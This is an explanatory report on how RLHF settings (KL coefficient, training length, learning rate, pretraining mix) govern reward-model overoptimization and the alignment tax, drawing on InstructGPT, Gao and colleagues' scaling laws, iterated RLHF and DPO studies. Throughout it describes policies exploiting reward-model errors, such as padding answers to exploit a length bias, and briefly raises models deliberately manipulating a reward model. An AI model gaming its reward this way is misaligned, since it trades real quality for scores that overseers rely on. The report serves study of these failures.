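# How RLHF hyperparameters affect reward overoptimization and the alignment tax

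## What is being traded, and which settings control the trade?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict which answer people will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems built with RLHF.

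The reward model only approximates what people want. The language model's answers barely improve if it is trained too little against the reward model, but too much training leads to answers that score well and read badly. It may also weaken skills that training wasn't meant to change, such as translating French. Engineers balance these risks mainly with four settings: the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model (the KL penalty), the length of training, the learning rate, and the weight on any ordinary pretraining text mixed into the training.

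Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic case in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They covered InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made by fine-tuning its earlier language model GPT-3. Other methods have since been developed alongside this approach, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. But most RLHF implementations still use the KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

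### One prompt through three stages

One prompt written by OpenAI's contractors defines "serendipity" and asks for a sentence that uses the word. GPT-3, which was trained only to continue text from the internet, replies with more definitions of the word, each followed by the same instruction, as a school worksheet might.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A contractor writes a good answer (here, one sentence in which running into Margaret leads to meeting Tom), and training raises the probability that the model gives to that answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenAI had about 13,000 prompts for this stage. Reinforcement learning starts from the resulting model, and a frozen copy serves as the *reference policy*, which engineers use to measure how far later training has moved the model. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the language model in training,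 seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. InstructGPT's reference policy differed slightly from the supervised model used as a baseline in the human evaluations. It was trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, and a tenth of its training data was pretraining text.

In the second stage a contractor sees between four and nine responses to one prompt and ranks them. A ranking of four yields six pairs, a ranking of nine yields thirty-six. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training minimizes the average, over all pairs, of

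−log σ( r(x, better response) − r(x, worse response) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores is therefore a prediction in log odds. If one serendipity sentence scores a point more than another, the reward model predicts that a contractor will choose it about 73% of the time; with a lead of two points, about 88%. Only differences count in this loss, so OpenAI shifted the scale to give the contractors' own demonstrations an average of zero. The score r is the *proxy reward*.

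Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted contractors' choices almost as often as the contractors agreed with one another, which was about 73% of the time. The researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. But most of the comparisons were between answers from supervised models, so this accuracy doesn't guarantee that a reward model is a good proxy for human judgment of the stranger answers a policy may produce after long training.

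The third stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm of classic RLHF. OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 prompts from customers. The serendipity prompt came from contractors, so it only stands in for a customer prompt here. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it without human involvement, and the episode ends. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Within one batch, it gives no further credit for moving a token's probability more than about 20% from its old value.

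### Two separate losses

People care about the *gold reward*, the score from whatever represents true quality in an experiment, ideally human judgment. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of humans and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They could then measure both the gold and proxy rewards as often as they liked.

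*Overoptimization* is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, and they fitted a curve to the rise and fall of the gold reward. On the serendipity prompt, suppose contractors slightly prefer fuller answers, and the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality. At first a fuller answer may be better, but later the policy can keep raising its score by padding answers after the extra length has stopped helping. The finished InstructGPT restates the definition before it offers its sentence, though one sample cannot show whether the reward model is the cause. InstructGPT also sometimes hedged over simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when somebody fires a cannonball at it. Ouyang and colleagues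 suspected a similar cause, since they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters.

The *alignment tax* is the loss of skill on other tasks that alignment training causes. The phrase is older than RLHF on chat models. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces it to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Their circle used it more broadly, as EA Forum's *alignment tax* page still does, for any additional cost of making an AI system aligned, which would include computing time. InstructGPT needed little extra computing time, since the reinforcement learning of its largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for the pretraining of GPT-3.

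Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, made the alignment tax measurable on benchmarks. To see whether an aligned model performs worse than the raw one, they tested coding and word prediction with and without a long prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations. They also tested models fine-tuned to behave as if that prompt were present. Neither treatment involves reinforcement learning, and Askell and colleagues warned that heavier interventions might still reduce performance. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the term to RLHF, to describe the drops they saw on public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense completion and French-to-English translation. They worried that if aligned models are less capable, people have a reason to use unaligned ones.

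Overoptimization and the alignment tax can arise in the same training run, but they have different causes. Overoptimization requires an error in the reward model, whereas a policy trained on English instructions might forget some of its French even if the reward model were perfect. A policy might also overoptimize by padding every answer and still keep all its old skills. Detecting overoptimization requires gold judgments of answers to the kind of prompt used in training, and detecting the tax requires benchmarks unrelated to those prompts, so a good result on one test does not rule out the other problem.

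### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The usual yardstick for the policy's movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy P and a reference policy Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

with the sum running over every possible response y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the serendipity prompt has only two possible responses, a plain sentence and a sentence with the definition in front. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the policy gives the plain one 0.9 and the other 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats.

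A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so engineers use samples instead, as Lambert explains. They draw responses from the policy being trained and take the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each one. In the example, the plain sentence gives ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the padded one gives ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. A single sample can therefore be negative, but the average over nine plain sentences and one padded one is 0.37, as before.

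People call this number the *KL distance*, but the name is loose because the result depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives 0.51. RLHF normally puts the policy first, which makes the penalty large where the policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy almost never produces, and small where the policy drops responses. If the policy stopped producing the padded sentence altogether, the KL distance would be only 0.69 nats, whereas in the opposite order it would be infinite. A policy can therefore lose much of its variety at a modest KL distance.

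Gao and colleagues plot their results against d, the square root of the KL distance, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in probabilities. Moving from 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 gives a KL distance of 0.020 nats, and moving twice as far, to 0.7/0.3, gives 0.082, about four times as much. Measured by d, the second move is about twice as large as the first.

### The objective and its four settings

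All of this comes together in the objective that Ouyang and colleagues maximized. They called the method PPO-ptx, for PPO with pretraining text mixed in. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, it reads

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

where E means an average. The first average runs over customer prompts x and the responses y that the policy itself has just written to them. The second runs over passages z that OpenAI drew at random from GPT-3's training data.

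The first term, r(x, y), is the proxy reward for the response. The second, the KL penalty, subtracts the sampled log-ratio multiplied by the KL coefficient β. OpenAI set β to 0.02, so a response loses one point of reward for every 50 nats by which its log-probability under the policy exceeds that under the reference policy. Over a response of 100 tokens, 50 nats makes each token about 1.65 times as probable, on average, as under the reference policy. A one-point lead in reward corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons, so the policy can move some distance from the reference on a single response before the penalty cancels a gain of that size.

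The third term is ordinary language modelling. log π(z) is large when the policy predicts a passage z of pretraining text well, which is what GPT-3 was originally trained to do. The pretraining coefficient γ sets the term's weight, and with γ at zero the method is plain PPO. OpenAI chose γ = 27.8 after a sweep and used eight pretraining passages for every episode of reinforcement learning, about two million passages in all. The values γ = 27.8 and β = 0.02 are not directly comparable, because β converts nats into reward while γ scales the pretraining gradient relative to the reinforcement learning gradient.

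The KL penalty and the pretraining term act on different text. OpenAI computed the KL penalty only on the policy's answers to customer prompts, and its prompt data were more than 96% English, so a change in how the policy handles French barely affects the penalty. The pretraining term covers the full range of text in GPT-3's training data.

| Setting | What it directly changes | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
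| KL coefficient (β) | The reward a response loses per nat of log-ratio to the reference policy | 0.02 |
| Training length | How many responses the policy writes and learns from | 256,000 episodes, in batches of 512 |
| Learning rate | The size of each step in the model's weights | Scanned from 2.55 to 25.5 millionths for the two smaller models; two values tried for the largest |
| Pretraining coefficient (γ) | The pull of pretraining text relative to the pull of the reward | 27.8; zero for plain PPO |

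The coefficients β and γ change the objective, and therefore which policy is optimal. Training length and learning rate instead affect how far the policy moves towards that optimum. InstructGPT was trained for 256,000 episodes, or about 500 batches, with each prompt used roughly eight times.

PPO also restrains the policy even when β is zero. Gao and colleagues point out that the algorithm implicitly penalizes divergence from a *recent* version of the policy, which slows the growth of the KL distance from the starting model. But because that recent version changes during training, the penalty limits the size of each update without bounding the total change over many updates.

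## How does real quality change as a policy is trained harder against a reward model?

Real quality rises at first and then falls, while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Some of the earliest evidence comes from human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using much the same recipe as the later InstructGPT, including the KL penalty. The models are small and old by current standards, but people judged the summaries, whereas the later experiments in this section all use a model as the judge.

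Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with this recipe to Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%.

To test how far they could optimize an earlier version of their reward model, Stiennon's team trained a range of policies against it with different values of β, the KL penalty coefficient, and asked labelers to compare the results with the human-written summaries. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the supervised model. Three policies with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving β multiplied the distance by five. Another policy reached 250 nats. For a 48-token summary, 19 nats means each token is, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as under the supervised model, and 250 nats means it is about 180 times as probable.

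Labelers judged that light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization increased, their preference for the summaries fell below what the reward model predicted. Eventually the two became anti-correlated, meaning that labelers tended to like higher-scoring summaries less.

This happened even though the reward models were good by ordinary measures. When labelers made small edits that improved a summary, the final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. A reward model can therefore be nearly as accurate as people on average and still be biased towards longer summaries, and a policy can learn to exploit that bias during training.

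Proxies other than learned reward models also have this problem. Stiennon and colleagues optimized summaries for ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference. Quality peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level. So the peak depends on how good the proxy is, but measuring that dependence with human labelers takes a lot of time. The comparisons for this one project took thousands of hours.

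### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. The proxies were deliberately smaller than the model that labelled the pairs. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this difference imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture.

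In the main runs, the researchers then used PPO to train a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. The KL coefficient was zero in all but one experiment, so in the others the reward included no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Afterwards they shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

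The simulated judge (the gold model) and the proxy model were both built on GPT-3, and Gao and colleagues warn that their errors may be correlated in ways that a person's and a reward model's are not. The simulation also leaves out any mismatch between what labelers choose and what they want. The main reason to trust it is that it reproduces the rise and fall in quality that Stiennon's labelers reported.

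Besides PPO, the team tested a method that involves no training of the policy at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the starting model writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n means harder optimization. The KL distance of the resulting policy follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms, as everywhere in this section. That gives 1.4 nats for the best of 10, 3.6 for the best of 100 and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

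One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was the correct answer, a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.95 with the proxy and 0.55 with the gold model. Scores on single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

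Those averages fit two simple formulas. With R for the gold reward and d for the square root of the KL distance, they are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b are fitted to the data separately for each method. The paper calls them α and β, but this report reserves β for the KL coefficient. In both formulas, a sets the initial climb and b sets how quickly the climb turns into a fall.

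The best-of-n formula passed a harder test than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several shapes on data they already had, and checked it by fitting the early part of each run and extrapolating to the rest. The reinforcement-learning formula is certainly wrong near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. A variant with log(1 + d) fixes this but extrapolates much worse, so the team kept the simpler formula, which describes the middle and later stages of training but not the first few steps.

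Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, while PPO changes the policy step by step and builds up far more KL distance for the same improvement. Ten nats is therefore a lot of optimization for best-of-n but not much for PPO. The methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL distance, although PPO's gold reward peaks somewhat higher.

### Where the peak lies

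The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For the reinforcement-learning curve, the slope is

dR/dd = a − b·log d − b

Setting this to zero gives log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

and substituting d* back into the curve gives a peak reward of b·d*. The reward returns to zero where a = b·log d, at d = exp(a/b), which is e (about 2.72) times d*. In terms of KL distance, which is d squared, a run loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak.

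For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.4, then d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5. This corresponds to a KL distance of about 20 nats and a peak reward of about 1.8.

| KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

Most of the gain comes early, with 85% of it in the first 5 nats. The curve is also quite flat around the peak. A policy that stops at half the peak's KL distance still has 95% of the peak reward, and one that goes to twice the peak's KL distance has 92%. At four times the peak's KL distance, the policy loses nearly 40% of the gain. These last three percentages don't depend on a or b, since the reward at c times d* is always c(1 − log c) times the peak reward.

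The location of the peak is much more sensitive because it depends exponentially on the ratio a/b. If b falls from 0.40 to 0.35, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41, and the peak reward rises from 1.8 to 2.2. A KL distance that is safe with one reward model may be well past the peak with another.

For best-of-n, the same steps give a peak reward of a²/(4b) at d = a/(2b). The gain falls to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance at the peak.

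### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model would not make the gold reward fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Responses whose proxy score is 3 points above average then have gold scores that are, on average, 2 points above average, and the other point is noise. This ratio is the same however hard one selects for high proxy scores, so the gold reward keeps rising by two thirds of the proxy's gain.

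The gold reward did fall in the experiments, so there was another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, they had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where short ones would have been preferable.

This gives the two constants a rough meaning. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and how far a falls below the proxy's slope reflects noise. b reflects failures on unfamiliar responses, which get worse as the policy moves away from the text the reward model was trained on.

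The researchers did not expect their models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that are. The curves are therefore a poor basis for extrapolating to models much stronger than the GPT-3 family of 2022.

### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, real quality peaks at a higher level and after more optimization. In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of the coefficient *a* fitted reward models of every size. Only *b* changed, falling smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. On the interpretation above, larger reward models fail less badly on unfamiliar text.

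A better reward model raises the *gold–KL frontier*, the best gold reward reached at each KL distance. Training longer against the same reward model only moves the policy along the frontier. In Gao's one experiment with a KL penalty, the penalty did not raise the frontier either.

More comparisons also help, once there are more than about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of all sizes predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance, and larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving. Collecting new comparisons helped much more than repeating old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, where 0.693 is pure guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, the gold reward improved steadily with more data, but a and b followed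 no pattern as clean as the one for model size.

Policy size had little effect on where the gold reward peaked. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was nearly identical. So the larger policy did not exploit the reward model noticeably sooner, though one might expect a more capable policy to. A second comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

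### How much more data is worth

Three researchers at MIT took up the question of data that the 2022 curves had left open. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much gold reward a policy can gain if its reward model learned from M comparisons and it may move at most K nats from the reference policy. Their answer is that the gain grows as

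√( min(log M, K) )

up to a constant factor. Whichever of the two resources is scarcer sets the limit.

Suppose the initial policy samples at random from a large pool of responses whose gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy trained to a KL divergence of at most K nats from this initial policy can do about as well as drawing e^K responses at random and keeping the best. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

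The amount of comparison data sets a separate ceiling on the gain in real quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and, under the model's assumptions, give no information about any other response. Even a perfect learner could only pick the best of those 2M, for a gain of about σ√(2 log 2M). The full bound also depends on p, the fraction of responses in the pool that are suitable answers to a given prompt, since a comparison of two poems is little help with a question about code. The researchers also constructed a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of the ceiling, so the bound can't be lowered by more than that factor.

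The logarithm makes extra data a slow way to improve. In the simplest case, with p set aside and enough KL to spend, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 multiplies the achievable gain by

√( log 100,000 / log 10,000 ) = √(11.5 / 9.2) = 1.12

or 12% more gain for ten times the labelling. If only one response in a hundred suits a given prompt, the same increase is worth about 22%, because the useful data start from a lower base. The KL budget that matches the data grows slowly as well, by only 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase. With a smaller budget, part of what the comparisons reveal goes unused; with a larger one, the policy risks overoptimization.

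To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with much newer models. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they swept best-of-n up to n = 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. This is good evidence that gains slow down sharply with more data.

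The exact form is less certain. A line in plain log M explained 99.0%, and for the smallest proxy it was statistically indistinguishable from √(log M). When added noise flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fitted better. All of these fits include a free constant, so they test the shape of the curve but not the 12% figure, which assumes that the constant is zero. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the effect of more comparisons is mixed with the effect of more varied prompts.

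The largest limitation for RLHF is that the experiments didn't train a policy. They used best-of-n and *policy tilting*, which reweights a fixed set of responses from the reference model so that high-scoring ones become more likely. Tilting approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but PPO may produce a different policy. Best-of-8,192 is also only 8 nats from the starting model, while PPO runs commonly go well beyond that. Since PPO uses more KL for the same improvement, an engineer can't simply set its KL budget to log M. The result is better read as a ceiling on what a set of comparisons can support than as a forecast for a particular run, because the gold reward of a PPO run that uses too much KL may drop far below that ceiling.

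### Fresh comparisons as the policy changes

If the reward model fails on unfamiliar responses, one remedy is to pause training, have people compare the policy's latest responses, and train a new reward model on the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this with 4,037 comparisons between pairs of summaries from their 19-nat policy and 4,256 from their 9.4-nat policy, training the final reward model on these and all earlier labels. The policy that won 61% of its comparisons against human summaries was trained against this final reward model and was 18 nats from its starting point.

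Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies for such repeated rounds. Divide a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, and suppose that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and k of them give

R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The bonus over a single round is b·d·log k. It offsets only the damage captured by b, since noise does the same damage however often the reward model changes. By the earlier derivation, the peak moves to k times the old d*, and the peak reward also grows k-fold. In the illustration with a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.8 at 20 nats to 7.2 at about 320 nats. This gain is implausibly large, and the researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, when each step becomes very short.

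In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy with 410 million parameters against proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with almost no KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

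In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at large KL distances, as long as each round's policy started from the supervised model. But the improvements shrank after three rounds. A little overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setup, and nothing close to a fourfold peak appeared.

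Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked clearly better than the other ways of reusing the data, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Some of that advantage must come from having more data, since the round-four reward model was trained on four times as many comparisons as the round-one model. More data can't be the whole explanation, because reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons, or on a mixed sample of the same size, also prevented the collapse. Averaging or combining the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one, at least with the smaller proxies.

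The starting policy mattered even more. Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from where the previous one stopped, but when Wolf and colleagues did this, the policy could not recover from overoptimization in the early rounds. It had lost much of its variety, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in rounds three and four. Restarting from the supervised model in every round was the most reliable, though it discards the earlier training. Starting from a blend of old and new weights fell in between and did better with the larger proxy. Repeated rounds helped in these experiments because the reward model improved, not because several short training runs were chained into a long one. The experiments used small models and a simulated judge, so it remains unclear how many rounds would be worthwhile in a large system.

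### The same curve in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so it might seem immune to overoptimization. It isn't, because the reward model is still there in disguise. For any reward r, the policy that best balances the reward against a KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Read backwards, every policy implies a reward:

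r(x, y) = β·log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts people's choices, using the same logistic loss as an ordinary reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for Gao's curve in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logistic loss with other functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

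Quality again rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. The runs with a small β, which lets the policy stray furthest, did best after a quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons, and got worse over the rest as their KL distance kept rising. This decline happened within a single pass over the data, which engineers sometimes treat as safe because the model never sees an example twice.

Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL distance. A quadratic curve in d, which Gao's team had found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The experiment therefore confirms that quality rises and then falls, and that d is a useful measure of distance, but it doesn't show whether the logarithmic formula is better than the simpler quadratic in d.

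The cause differs somewhat from that in PPO, where the policy keeps producing new responses and the reward model misjudges some of them. DPO doesn't score new responses. Rafailov and colleagues explain that its comparisons cover a tiny part of all possible text and provide no information about the rest. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and the data contain one comparison in which A beats B and one in which B beats A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves that, and so does one that gives them 1% each and puts 98% on C, which isn't in either comparison.

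Policy size mattered here, unlike in Gao's experiments. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly overoptimized at all. This is probably because the policy in DPO is also the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model, which Gao's team had found harder to exploit.

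Smaller models also relied more on length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL distance and win rate but did not remove the overoptimization, so length was not the only feature the models exploited. The training statistics would not have revealed the decline. Within a given model size, neither the loss nor the implied reward's accuracy on comparisons was closely related to how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries.

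## How do training length and learning rate set how far a policy moves?

Gao's curves show how much real quality to expect at each KL distance. Engineers set that distance indirectly, through the number of training steps and the learning rate.

### From training steps to KL distance

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadrupled it. Its square root, d, grew roughly in proportion to the steps, which is why Gao's formula for repeated rounds of RLHF treats d as additive. With a strong enough penalty, KL distance levels off.

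The squared growth in KL distance makes sense if successive PPO updates push the policy in much the same direction. The changes in probability then add up in proportion to the number of steps, and KL distance grows with the square of the total change. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, so the total change would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and KL distance would grow in proportion to the number of steps. The squared growth therefore suggests that most of Gao's updates pushed in a similar direction, as one might expect when the reward model never changes.

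This turns the overoptimization curve into a curve over training time. If d grows by s per step, then after t steps d = s·t, and the gold reward is

R = s·t·(a − b·log(s·t))

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4 again, and suppose that a run covers 5 nats in its first 100 steps.

| Steps | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 200 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
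| 400 | 80 | 8.9 | 1.11 |
| 544 | 148 | 12.2 | about 0 |

Going from 100 steps to 200 moves the policy from 5 nats to 20, where the gain peaks. Going from 200 to 400 moves it to 80 nats and loses nearly 40% of that gain. Overshooting the peak by a given factor does much more harm in steps than in nats, because doubling the steps quadruples the distance. Training for 25% too many steps loses only 3% of the gain, but training for 2.7 times the best number of steps loses all of it.

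The number of steps needed to reach the peak differs between models. Gao's policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL distance, but the larger one needed more steps to get there because its KL distance was lower after the same number of steps. The proportionality between d and steps also assumes a constant learning rate. If the rate falls linearly to zero and d is proportional to the sum of the learning rates so far, the first half of the steps produces three quarters of the final d. A step count is therefore a poor substitute for measuring KL distance. Lambert notes that researchers monitor KL distance closely during training, partly because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model.

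### What limits a single update

Each training update computes which way to change every weight in the network, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. As a result, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate per update, whether the gradient is large or small.

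InstructGPT trained on 500 batches of eight minibatches each, which makes 4,000 updates. At a learning rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁶, a weight that moved in the same direction at every update would end up about 0.01 from where it started, while one that moved up and down at random would typically end up only 0.00016 away, about 63 times less. The total movement therefore depends on how consistently the updates push in the same direction, as well as on the learning rate and the number of steps.

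PPO adds a limit of its own. For each token in a response, let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the response. Let A be the advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A )

where the clip function replaces any ρ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ρ above 1.2 with 1.2. Once ρ passes 1.2 for a token that was better than expected, the expression is flat, and the token no longer pushes the weights.

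Since ρ compares the policy only with the one that generated the current batch, the limit resets with every batch. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.1% and every batch raises it by the full 20%. After ten batches its probability is 0.6%, and after thirty it is 24%, or 237 times its starting value, even though no single batch has exceeded the limit. A run like InstructGPT's would still have 470 batches to go.

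Clipping indirectly slows the growth of KL distance. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty did, though they couldn't explain why. Runs with an explicit penalty had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so the team left the penalty out of its other experiments.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares training image generators with a comparison policy, an older copy of the model, that follows the current model either slowly or quickly. The fast copy sped up training, but the KL divergence became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which satisfied a reward for legible text but lost the rest of the scene. This is only an analogy for language models, and it doesn't explain why Gao's explicit penalty did worse.

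### How OpenAI varied both settings

Ouyang and colleagues tested learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5 on the InstructGPT policies with 1.3 billion and 6 billion parameters, both with pretraining text mixed in (PPO-ptx) and without it (plain PPO). Every plain PPO run above 8.05e-6 diverged. That rate is only about three times the lowest one tested, so plain PPO had a narrow usable range. PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the team could try only 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6.

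Keeping the learning rate low enough to avoid divergence doesn't prevent overoptimization, which is a separate problem. Training breaks down in a diverging run, but an overoptimizing run may look healthy, with a proxy reward that rises smoothly to the end. OpenAI chose its final models using human ratings of their answers on a seven-point scale, and such ratings can detect both problems.

The team also doubled the training length of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model, from 256,000 to 512,000 episodes, with three random seeds. They tracked its scores on two reading tests: DROP, whose questions require counting or comparing figures in a passage, and SQuADv2, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. On both tests, the model began above GPT-3 and ended slightly below it. This decline is part of the alignment tax, and it appeared even though the team included pretraining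 text in the training to prevent such losses.

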